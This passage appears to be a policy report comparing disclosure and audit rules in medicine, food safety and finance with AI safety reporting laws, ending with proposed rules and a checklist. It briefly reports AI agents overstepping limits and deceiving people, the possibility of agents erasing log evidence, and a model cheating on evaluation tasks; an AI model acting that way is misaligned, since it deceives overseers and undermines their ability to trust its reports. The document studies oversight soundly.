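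Outside tests are usually too small to check such a low rate. Even if all 43 of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 had been clean, the rule would have excluded only rates above about 7%.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. The rule of three can't give a reliable upper limit on how often agents do this, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on the list.

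## Disclosure rules tried in medicine, food safety, finance and journalism

A list of known AI incidents omits any that nobody detected, much as a drug company's published trials omit those it never wrote up. Regulators and editors in older fields have dealt for decades with insiders who withhold evidence or release it selectively, and researchers have measured compliance with some of the resulting rules.

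### The FDA's policy on outside comment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first tried a close-hold embargo in January 2011, when a press officer openly told reporters that they could not call around for comment before 1 p.m. That June, the agency promised to let reporters seek outside comment, but by early 2014 it was using close-hold embargoes again.

Scientific American later obtained the FDA's plan for a 2014 briefing on an advertising campaign. Staff considered coverage "guaranteed" but wanted "an opportunity to shape the news stories". They invited ten reporters from major outlets, and all but the *New York Times* ran stories the next day. Apart from the late reactions on NPR and CNN, the stories included no new outside comment. CBS used a two-month-old quotation from the head of another government health agency. None of the outlets mentioned the embargo.

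The second briefing, on 23 April 2014, covered proposed rules for electronic cigarettes. Within about three hours, the FDA heard that a reporter was trying to arrange an interview with a member of Congress. The interview would take place after the embargo, but an official told everyone by email that outreach "of any kind" was forbidden and that violators would miss future briefings. The first Associated Press story quoted two FDA officials and nobody else. Its reporter added outside comments later that day, but did not mention that a federal court had blocked the agency's earlier attempt to regulate the product. When the *Times* disclosed the briefing's terms in one sentence, an FDA official complained and its reporter apologised.

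Officials who broke the FDA's own policy faced no stated penalty, although reporters who broke the embargo risked losing access. The officials' breach left no public record. The journalist Charles Seife had to file freedom of information requests to document it and then sued for more records, according to Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016). The policy was still officially in force that year, but the FDA would not answer specific questions about whether it was complying. When a journalist challenged the US Chemical Safety Board over the same practice, the board immediately promised to drop it.

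The Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics had a looser rule for its 2014 gravitational-wave announcement. Reporters could seek comment from people on an approved list, which included no experimentalists. Michael Lemonick, one of about a dozen chosen reporters, covered the announcement for *Time* and told Scientific American that he felt like a fool in retrospect. A rule that required only some outside comment would have allowed this list. The FDA's 2011 policy, as written, was better because it let reporters choose whom to ask.

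### Trial registration

Medical researchers register a trial by entering its design in a public database. The design includes the primary outcome, which is the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. If they name the primary outcome before seeing the results, they can't measure 20 things and then present the most flattering one as the point of the trial. A 1997 law created the main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

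Many researchers did not register their clinical trials on ClinicalTrials.gov until journal editors intervened. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, began refusing to publish unregistered trials. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who worked on the register, found that it grew 73% between May and October that year, from 13,153 to 22,714 entries. But companies left the primary outcome field blank for about a quarter of the studies they added in those months.

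*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides evidence that registration matters. It covers 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

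Selective reporting could explain a fall this large. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome after seeing the data, about half the later trials could have looked successful, close to the proportion before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute's own staff were directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparison treatments are a less likely explanation,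 since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%).

Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so the researchers probably registered them partway through. Registration could have limited what they reported, but it came too late to influence the original design.

The earlier trials also more often used measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are usually easier to improve than the number of deaths. By a rough sorting of the listed outcomes, 16 of the earlier trials did so, compared with 4 of the later ones. But the choice of outcome does not account for the change, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, successes still fell from 7 of 14 earlier trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

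At most two of the 25 later trials found a benefit, although companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25. This suggests that a company's contribution matters less when someone else controls the trial and the outcome is on record. It doesn't refute the funding effect, because a public institute ran or oversaw these trials.

A register helps only if somebody compares it with the published paper. In the COMPare project (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found that 58 of the papers omitted planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing the change. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Even editors who required registration often failed to hold researchers to what they had registered.

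### Reporting results and resisting sponsors

Registration shows that a trial exists, but not what it found. Under a 2007 American law, the sponsors of many trials must also post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day.

In a 2020 *Lancet* study, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report results. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and had done so on time for 41%. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. The FDA can fine sponsors that fail to report, but it had not fined any by then. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed.

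Reminders may help get trial results published where regulators don't use fines. Six national medicines regulators in Europe began prompting sponsors to publish missing results, according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for such reporting, called these efforts "remarkably successful" but said four other agencies seemed to be doing little or nothing.

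The editors also tried to limit sponsors' power over authors. In a joint editorial in September 2001, they said they would not consider studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They asked authors to describe the sponsor's role and said they might also ask for written confirmation that an author had full access to the data.

The effect on contracts seems to have been limited. A year later, Kevin Schulman and colleagues surveyed American medical schools and found that their agreements with companies often fell short of the editors' standards. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues (2016) examined the protocols of 647 company-sponsored trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that described an agreement on publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to review or reject the manuscript.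 Published papers rarely mentioned these agreements.

The 86% figure combines the right to review a paper with the stronger right to reject it, so it does not show how often a company could block publication. The figure also comes from the first years of the rule. Even so, an editor normally sees the manuscript but not the contract, and has to rely on the authors' account of what they signed.

### The EU's rules on food safety studies

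Companies that want to sell a pesticide or a GM crop in the European Union must supply safety studies, which they usually commission themselves. In 2017, the same year Monsanto's emails about ghostwriting were released, more than a million people signed a petition that called for a ban on glyphosate and asked regulators to rely only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The European Commission refused to propose a ban but promised a law on transparency. That law left companies commissioning their own studies.

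*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), often called the Transparency Regulation, has applied since March 2021. Before a study begins, a company and any EU laboratory carrying it out must each notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of the study's title, scope, laboratory and expected dates. When the company later applies for approval, EFSA publishes the supporting data except for parts it accepts as confidential.

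The two notifications let EFSA check the company's list of studies against the laboratories' lists. A company that ran three tests and submitted only the reassuring one would have to explain the other two. EFSA can suspend its assessment for six months if the explanation is inadequate, according to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023). An application is normally invalid if it relies on a study that nobody notified EFSA about.

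The rules have two limits. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it receives an application, so outsiders may never learn of a study if the company finds a problem and abandons the product. The rules also cover only studies that companies commission to support an application or a notification, so Séralini's team would not have had to register its rat study.

Companies were slow to adapt. *Meat-Milk*, a Romanian trade publication, reported that EFSA had rejected 10 of the first 19 novel food applications it checked under the new system, all for breaches of the notification rules. In six of those cases, the notification arrived after the study had begun. A guest article in NutraIngredients (2023) describes the penalty as a six-month wait before resubmission.

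Most of these companies were probably not hiding evidence of harm. According to the same article, applicants had generally notified their animal and human safety studies correctly, and 71% of the tests that caused problems concerned a food's composition or stability. The penalty was serious enough to get companies' attention, but they often incurred it over routine laboratory work.

EFSA had received notifications of 26,473 studies by late 2024, according to its slides (EFSA, 2024). Its annual report for 2025 records 518 decisions on what companies could keep confidential (EFSA, 2026). Publishing a study doesn't show that the laboratory did the work properly, so EFSA also has some studies audited. In one of the 17 audits finished by the end of 2025, national inspectors could not confirm that the laboratory had followed good practice. Seventeen audits are too few to estimate how common such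 problems are, but reading the published study might not have revealed this one.

Companies want lighter rules. In May 2025, business groups complained in the *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025) that notification and confidentiality checks burdened applicants, especially small firms. That November, in *Urgent Action for a More Efficient EU Risk Assessment* (2025), 24 trade associations called for a review of the regulation. The European Public Health Association (EUPHA, 2025) also wanted simpler rules, but without weaker accountability.

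The complaint about delay is plausible, and EFSA itself has made speed its first priority. But in its annual report, EFSA lists poor-quality applications and a shortage of capacity to assess pesticides among the causes of delay. The drawbacks of notification are also easier to see than the benefit, because nobody can count the unfavourable studies that companies would otherwise have left out.

An official evaluation might have settled some of this. The law required the European Commission to evaluate EFSA's performance by 28 March 2026, according to the Commission's *Information on Commission's evaluation of EFSA's performance (2017-2024)* (2024). *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that the public consultation drew 188 responses, 59 of them from industry. In the foreword to its annual report, EFSA said the findings would help refine its strategy,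 but it did not say what they were.

### Selective disclosure in finance

In the 1990s, many American companies gave selected analysts or large investors early warning of their results, so they could trade before everyone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned this in October 2000 with Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD).

The rule covers "material" information, which is anything a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important when deciding whether to invest. If a company deliberately gives such information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, it must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information within 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure, or by the start of the next trading day if that is later. It can file a public form with the SEC or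 use another method that reaches investors broadly, such as a press release.

In its final rule, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC worried about unfair profits, but also that analysts might write favourable reports to keep their access. Some companies had reportedly shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. METR's critics have raised the same concern about outside AI evaluators.

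Regulation FD would not stop a close-hold embargo. The SEC first proposed to cover disclosures to anyone outside the company, but media organisations objected, and the final rule leaves out the press. It also exempts people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. A company may therefore still brief a chosen reporter, and the rule does not govern whom that reporter may call.

Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang (2003) found that companies published more forward-looking information about earnings after the rule took effect, although opponents had predicted they would say less. The study also found no sign that investors were less well informed before results came out. But Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira (2007) found that small companies lost analyst coverage and paid more to raise money. Both studies compare the periods before and after the rule,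 which took effect as technology shares were collapsing, so they cannot fully isolate its effect. Together, they suggest that the rule made disclosure more equal but reduced the attention some smaller companies received.

*SEC Regulation FD* explains that the SEC can seek penalties, but investors cannot sue over a breach of the rule alone. The SEC has enforced the rule occasionally. In 2021 it accused AT&T of privately steering analysts at about 20 firms to lower their revenue forecasts in 2016. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022, which was then a record for such a case but equal to only about half an hour of the company's revenue.

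### Records, dates and penalties

| Rule | Public record | Date to check | Penalty for a breach | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA embargo policy, 2011 | None of the terms offered to reporters | None | None stated for officials | At least two breaches in 2014 |
| Journals' registration rule, 2005 | Trial register | Registration, before patients enrol | No publication | Entries rose 73% in five months, but many papers departed from the plan |
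| US duty to post trial results, 2007 | Trial register | Usually a year after the trial ends | Fines, unused by 2020 | 41% on time |
| Journals' rule on sponsors, 2001 | Contracts usually private | None | No publication | Sponsors often kept review rights |
| EU study notification, 2021 | Published once a company applies | Before the study starts | Rejection or a six-month delay | 10 of the first 19 novel food applications failed |
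| Regulation FD, 2000 | Company announcements | Same time, or about a day if accidental | SEC action | More public guidance, with occasional cases |

Medical editors threatened to refuse publication under two of the rules in the table, one on trial registration and the other on sponsors' control. Researchers rushed to register their trials, which anyone could verify, while restrictive contracts, which editors seldom saw, remained common. The rules on registering trials and reporting their results use the same register but carry different penalties. An editor can reject an unregistered trial with a letter, whereas the FDA has to begin formal proceedings before it can fine a sponsor for missing results, and for years it did not.

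These comparisons are suggestive at best. Registering a trial takes much less work than preparing its results, which may explain part of the difference in compliance. Still, the European food rules fit the same pattern, since EFSA can reject an application without going to court and the applicant needs EFSA's assessment to get approval.

The FDA's embargo policy had no such enforcement. Reporters could create a public record themselves, as the *Times* did with one sentence, but the officials who had broken the policy also chose whom to invite to the next briefing.

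## Testing disclosure rules for AI safety reports

AI developers in the United States are now covered by disclosure laws enforced with fines and by a set of White House pledges, which carry no fines. The laws mostly govern when a developer must publish. They give outside evaluators no right to publish their findings and barely address press briefings.

### Laws and commitments in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, archived by AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires them to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far they involved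 outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

The deadline depends on when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available for others to use. On a plain reading, OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol counted, and the company published a system card that day. Announcing a model that nobody can use yet does not count. OpenAI publicised o3's mathematics score about four months before it released the model, and a law like SB 53 would not have required a report until the release.

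The duty also covers "a substantially modified version" of a model, but large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. This can lead to disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think update in February.

Under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. These duties apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. If OpenAI cuts something from a report that METR publishes itself, the law doesn't require either of them to tell readers.

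SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. The ban presumably covers press briefings, since it isn't limited to written reports. But a company could obey it and still forbid reporters to contact anyone for comment.

ARI, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California would probably enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. ARI quoted the state's own report on frontier AI policy, which used the example of the tobacco industry to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient".

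New York's RAISE Act, with amendments the governor signed in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has rules on timing and redactions that match California's almost word for word. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Failing to publish a required report is a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

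Illinois went further and required audits. Most of its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

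The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer chooses the auditor and may restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. The developer also publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials get the same redacted version.

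This is an audit in the sense used here, but much of the standard is the developer's own safety framework. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its framework, even if the framework was weak.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but publish a summary only where that helps assess or reduce the risk. They also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a model already on the market and publish their findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluations but does not specify what that means in practice.

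The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December each must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

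The auditors have no deadline. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that company boards would review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). None of the dated commitments requires anyone to publish those reports.

| Measure | Timing | Evaluators' freedom to publish | Press briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report by deployment | No right | Only a ban on misleading statements |
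| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | Report by deployment | No right | Only a ban on misleading statements |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2027, audits from 2028) | Report by deployment, audit report within 30 days of receipt | Developer publishes the auditor's report | Only a ban on misleading statements |
| EU code of practice | Report to the AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Some protection after a model's release | No rule |
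| White House Accord | Auditor hired by 31 December, no date for findings | No commitment announced | No commitment announced |

### Proposals for audits and audit cards

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would see everything.

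They also want each finding to expire when an assumption behind it stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. An auditor would record these assumptions. This would have helped readers in August, when OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT under the old name.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a cheaper measure. An audit card is a structured statement of the circumstances of an evaluation, and it can be a section of an existing report. It covers six things:

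- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
- how they did it
- what access, time and money they had
- how the company selected and paid them
- whether anyone reviewed the work, and how to request a correction

The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The scores measure how thoroughly each report covered an item, not the quality of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment.

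Only three of the 20 reports scored anything for selection and payment, and all three came from developers. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and AISI all scored zero, so these evaluators had not disclosed terms that affect their independence. METR has since improved, and its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a statement of those terms. The sample of 20 hand-scored reports is small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to depend on the scoring.

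AEF-1 (2025) is the closest thing to a common standard for outside evaluations. It sets "minimum operating conditions", including "sufficient technical access" to whatever the evaluator is assessing. That principle is sensible, but it can't settle whether five days is enough.

### Eight candidate rules

These proposals and the older rules from medicine, food safety and finance suggest eight rules for safety claims:

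1. Journalists who receive material under embargo may show it to outside experts who accept the same embargo.
2. The evidence for a claim appears no later than the publicity for it.
3. Evaluators publish without the developer's approval. The developer may redact only on listed grounds, and the text marks every cut.
4. Outside evaluators get a minimum period of access before launch.
5. The developer registers its safety tests in advance and reports all the results.
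6. Every report discloses its funding and the relevant contract terms.
7. The publisher keeps a dated public record of corrections.
8. Where the details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body that has examined them confirms the claim.

The table below estimates what each rule would have done in three releases: the 2012 rat study, the FDA's April 2014 briefing on electronic cigarettes, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. All the entries are guesses, but those marked "J" rest mainly on judgement, while the others follow closely from what is known about the release. The estimates also assume that everyone obeys the rule, although the FDA did not in 2014.

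| Rule | Rat study | FDA briefing | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside comment | Changed first coverage, shortened lag by up to a day | Changed first coverage, shortened lag by hours | Nothing (J) |
| Evidence with publicity | Nothing to the lag, but raw data up to 21 months sooner (J) | Nothing (J) | Nothing (J) |
| No approval right | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing (J) |
| Minimum access | Shortened lag by up to a day, perhaps changed first coverage (J) | Nothing (J) | Perhaps changed first coverage (J) |
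| Registered tests | Perhaps changed first coverage (J) | Nothing | Unknown |
| Funding and terms | Perhaps changed first coverage (J) | Changed first coverage slightly (J) | Nothing |
| Record of corrections | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Briefed body | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing (J) |

The choice of releases explains many of these results. Two of the three had a close-hold embargo, so a rule against such embargoes was bound to score well. In all three, an outsider commented within about a day, so no rule could shorten the review lag by much. Several of the rules would help more in cases where the evidence arrived late or the developer edited the outside report.

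### Letting reporters call outsiders

Under an ordinary embargo, the reporters who told the Science Media Centre about the rat study could have sent the centre the paper. The Associated Press could also have included outside comment on the FDA's proposal in its first story, instead of adding it later that day.

The main objection to letting reporters consult outside experts under embargo is that the experts might leak the report. PLOS and PNAS already accept that risk and require the experts to observe the embargo too. A company has more to lose than a journal if an expert works for a competitor, so it could reasonably name rivals whom reporters may not consult. It should not give reporters a list of approved experts, which the gravitational-wave team did.

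Allowing reporters to consult independent experts will not achieve much if they don't do it, and few of the health stories that Bossema and colleagues studied quoted an independent expert. Malaurie would probably not have consulted one even with permission.

A law on this would be hard to pass, because media organisations objected when the SEC proposed to include them in Regulation FD. Newsrooms can enforce the rule themselves by refusing close-hold terms, or at least by printing those terms in the story.

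### Publishing the evidence with the claim

The rat study shows why this rule needs to define evidence. Séralini's paper came out on the day of the press conference, so the team would have complied under one reading of the rule. If the rule had covered raw data, EFSA would have had the full figures for its first review, though it would probably have reached the same verdict.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 Sol with the announcement, so the rule would have added little. It would have mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google published the model card late. SB 53 now covers that kind of delay. It doesn't cover claims made before a launch, such as the one OpenAI made about its safeguards before it released GPT-6 Astra. Tying the deadline to publicity instead of deployment would cover these claims too.

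Developers might leave some tests out of their system cards if reporting each extra test obliged them to publish the data behind it. SB 53 only encourages them to disclose more than the required minimum, and Anthropic's cards contain much that no law requires, including results that embarrass the company.

Regulation FD's record is mildly encouraging, because companies published more about their expected earnings after it took effect. But investors punish a listed company that stops discussing its earnings, and customers probably wouldn't punish an AI developer for a shorter system card. It would be safer to apply the rule only to claims that a company promotes in an announcement or a briefing. A developer could then still put an unpolished result in an appendix without having to release the full data set, and a company that said nothing about a claim until the evidence was ready would be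 serving the rule's purpose.

### Ending approval rights

METR says OpenAI's review did not change the substance or tone of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. If so, abolishing the approval right would not have changed the first news coverage, though readers could have trusted the report more. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a better test, because METR changed its tone after OpenAI commented. Without an approval right, the first news stories would probably have been harsher.

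Most of the legal wording for such a rule already exists. SB 53 lists grounds for redaction and requires developers to describe their redactions. A legislature could extend those duties to any evaluator's report that a developer has edited.

One weakness is that "trade secret" can cover almost anything a company would prefer not to disclose, and under SB 53 the developer initially decides what qualifies. In the EU's food safety system, EFSA makes that decision. An AI regulator with the same power would need staff who understand the material, but it would have far fewer documents to judge than EFSA does.

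As long as access remains voluntary, the best objection is still that companies could refuse to admit evaluators at all. Illinois law partly answers this, because from 2028 a large developer can't refuse its auditor the necessary material. But the law also lets the developer impose confidentiality, so the auditor gains access but no right to speak publicly. A legislature that compels access could also protect the auditor's right to publish its conclusions.

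Anthropic's terms for METR's October assessment also suggest that some companies will accept less control without a law.

### Time before launch

Outside evaluators often have only days with a model before its release. *Expanding External Access* reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With longer access, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find faults in those tests and rerun them.

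If METR had spent a few more weeks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have repaired the tasks on which the model cheated and given reporters a usable figure on the first day. But the model might have cheated on the repaired tasks too, so the entry in the table is "perhaps".

With a month's access to the rat study before publication, independent toxicologists could have had a serious written review ready on the day it was published, since EFSA's review took 15 days. The rule is a poor fit for a draft regulation such as the FDA's, because there is no product to test.

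Developers would mainly object to the delay. Twenty working days is four weeks, a third of the twelve weeks between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Other work could continue while outsiders tested, because a company runs its own final tests in the same weeks. A problem arises if the model changes during that time and the outsiders' results no longer apply to the released version.

*Expanding External Access* suggests giving outsiders more access the more a model has changed. For a minor update, they might only query the model. A large jump in ability would justify limited access to the model's internal workings and more information about its training and safeguards. For the largest jumps, outsiders might get full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The waiting period could scale the same way, so that a small update would not have to wait a month.

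A US executive order signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order suggests that officials consider a wait of a few weeks tolerable, though it is not a substitute for evaluators who publish their findings.

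More access also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can sometimes work out its size and design. An evaluator given a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. *Expanding External Access* recommends ordinary precautions from other industries, such as logs of who opened which file, accounts that expire automatically and rooms on the company's premises for the most sensitive documents. It judges that these would probably contain the danger. That may be right for the theft of documents, but a secure room doesn't stop visitors from later sharing what they remember.

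A minimum period makes more sense for product launches than for safety reports. Anthropic could have reduced the review lag for its August risk report from 67 days to zero by holding the report back until METR's first review was ready, but the public would then have had neither document until late October.

### Registering tests

If Séralini's team had registered its plan, reporters could have learned that the team had not designed the study to count tumours and that each group contained ten rats. It is less clear whether they would have understood why this mattered without a toxicologist's help. For GPT-5.6 Sol, registration would show whether OpenAI ran safety tests that it left out of the card. Only OpenAI knows that now, so the effect of registration is unknown.

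A public register has drawbacks. Séralini kept the project secret for fear of interference, and if an AI developer published its test questions early, later models might learn them. EFSA's system avoids part of the problem by keeping notifications private until a company applies for approval.

A developer could do something similar by publishing a digital fingerprint of its test plan, a short code computed from the text. After launch, it would release the plan, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm that the text had not changed. A dated fingerprint would have let outsiders check OpenAI's statement that it had pre-registered its thresholds for gpt-oss-120b.

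A fingerprint alone would not stop a company from filing several plans and revealing only the most flattering one. The register's operator would have to insist on seeing every plan a company had filed, and someone would have to compare the plans with the reports, as Goldacre's team did for medical trials.

Rigid plans would also work poorly for AI evaluation because testers often discover what matters along the way, as METR did with the cheating. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope when problems emerge. Medical journals let researchers report unplanned results if they label them as unplanned, and the same rule would work for AI evaluations. A register could also be limited to the tests used to decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold, which would spare developers the paperwork for thousands of routine runs.

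### Funding, contracts and corrections

If all the first stories about the rat study had described the confidentiality agreement and who paid for the work, more readers would have known to wait. Under a disclosure rule, readers of every outlet at the FDA's briefing, not just the *New York Times*, would have learned the briefing's terms. METR had already disclosed its terms for GPT-5.6 Sol voluntarily. A rule would also cover evaluators who are less insistent on disclosure, by overriding any clause that makes the agreement itself confidential.

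Publishing the terms does not remove the conflict of interest created when a developer pays its own auditor. Under the Illinois law, a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire another firm the next, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, which is a fair question, though Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance.

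One remedy is to have developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of the office that administers the RAISE Act. A state could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, so that no auditor would owe its contract to the company it examined. The number of qualified auditors would limit this at first, and officials might choose badly. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors.

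A record of corrections gets no credit in the table because corrections come after the first stories, but it becomes useful later. Anyone who had quoted the wrong risk rating in Anthropic's June summary for Fable 5 would need some way to learn it was wrong, and a note on the journal's page might have warned the agencies that went on citing the glyphosate review. A developer may worry that a long list of corrections looks careless. But if every developer has to keep a list, a company with no corrections will start to look less believable than one with a few.

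Small developers could afford these disclosures, which need little more than a web page, but registered tests and access for evaluators are expensive. The three state laws already separate the two kinds of burden. They require nothing of a developer below the computing threshold, and one above it with revenue of $500 million or less must publish only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Under any such threshold, however, a small company or a campaign group can still frighten or reassure the public without evidence. It is therefore better to apply the disclosure rules to everyone who publicises a safety claim.

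### When the details are dangerous

None of the three scored releases depended on information too dangerous to publish. December's cryptography announcement did, and the public had to rely on confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency without knowing what it had checked.

The reliability of such a confirmation depends on how independent the confirming body is and what work it did. A useful rule would make the body state what it examined, whether it reproduced the result and when it will reconsider the secrecy, all of which it could do without naming a cipher.

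A government that receives models early could serve as the briefed body, but only if people know how it conducts its reviews. On 9 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to President Trump, asking the White House to release the voluntary framework under the June executive order and objecting to a confidential process (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The good reasons for keeping a particular weakness secret don't apply to the procedure for reviewing it.

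Companies could also abuse the exception by calling any inconvenient detail dangerous, so the confirming body, not the company, should decide which details to withhold.

### A checklist for self-commissioned reports

A full audit requires non-public evidence, but a reader with only the published documents can still ask the following questions of any safety report that the product's maker wrote or paid for. Most of them apply equally to a campaign group's study.

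1. Who wrote the report, who paid for it, and could either of them have blocked publication?
2. When did the claim first reach the public, and when could outsiders first examine the evidence?
3. Which version of the product did the testers use, and with which safeguards?
4. Did they choose the tests and the pass marks before seeing the results, and does the report include every test?
5. Were there enough trials to detect the harm? If a test found no cases, what upper limit does the rule of three (3/*n*) give?
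6. Do the conclusions, and the press release, go further than the results?
7. Which outsiders saw the evidence, how long did they have, and did they run tests or only read the developer's account?
8. What did the developer redact, on what grounds, and does an important conclusion depend on it?
9. Has the publisher corrected the report, or changed the product, since it appeared?
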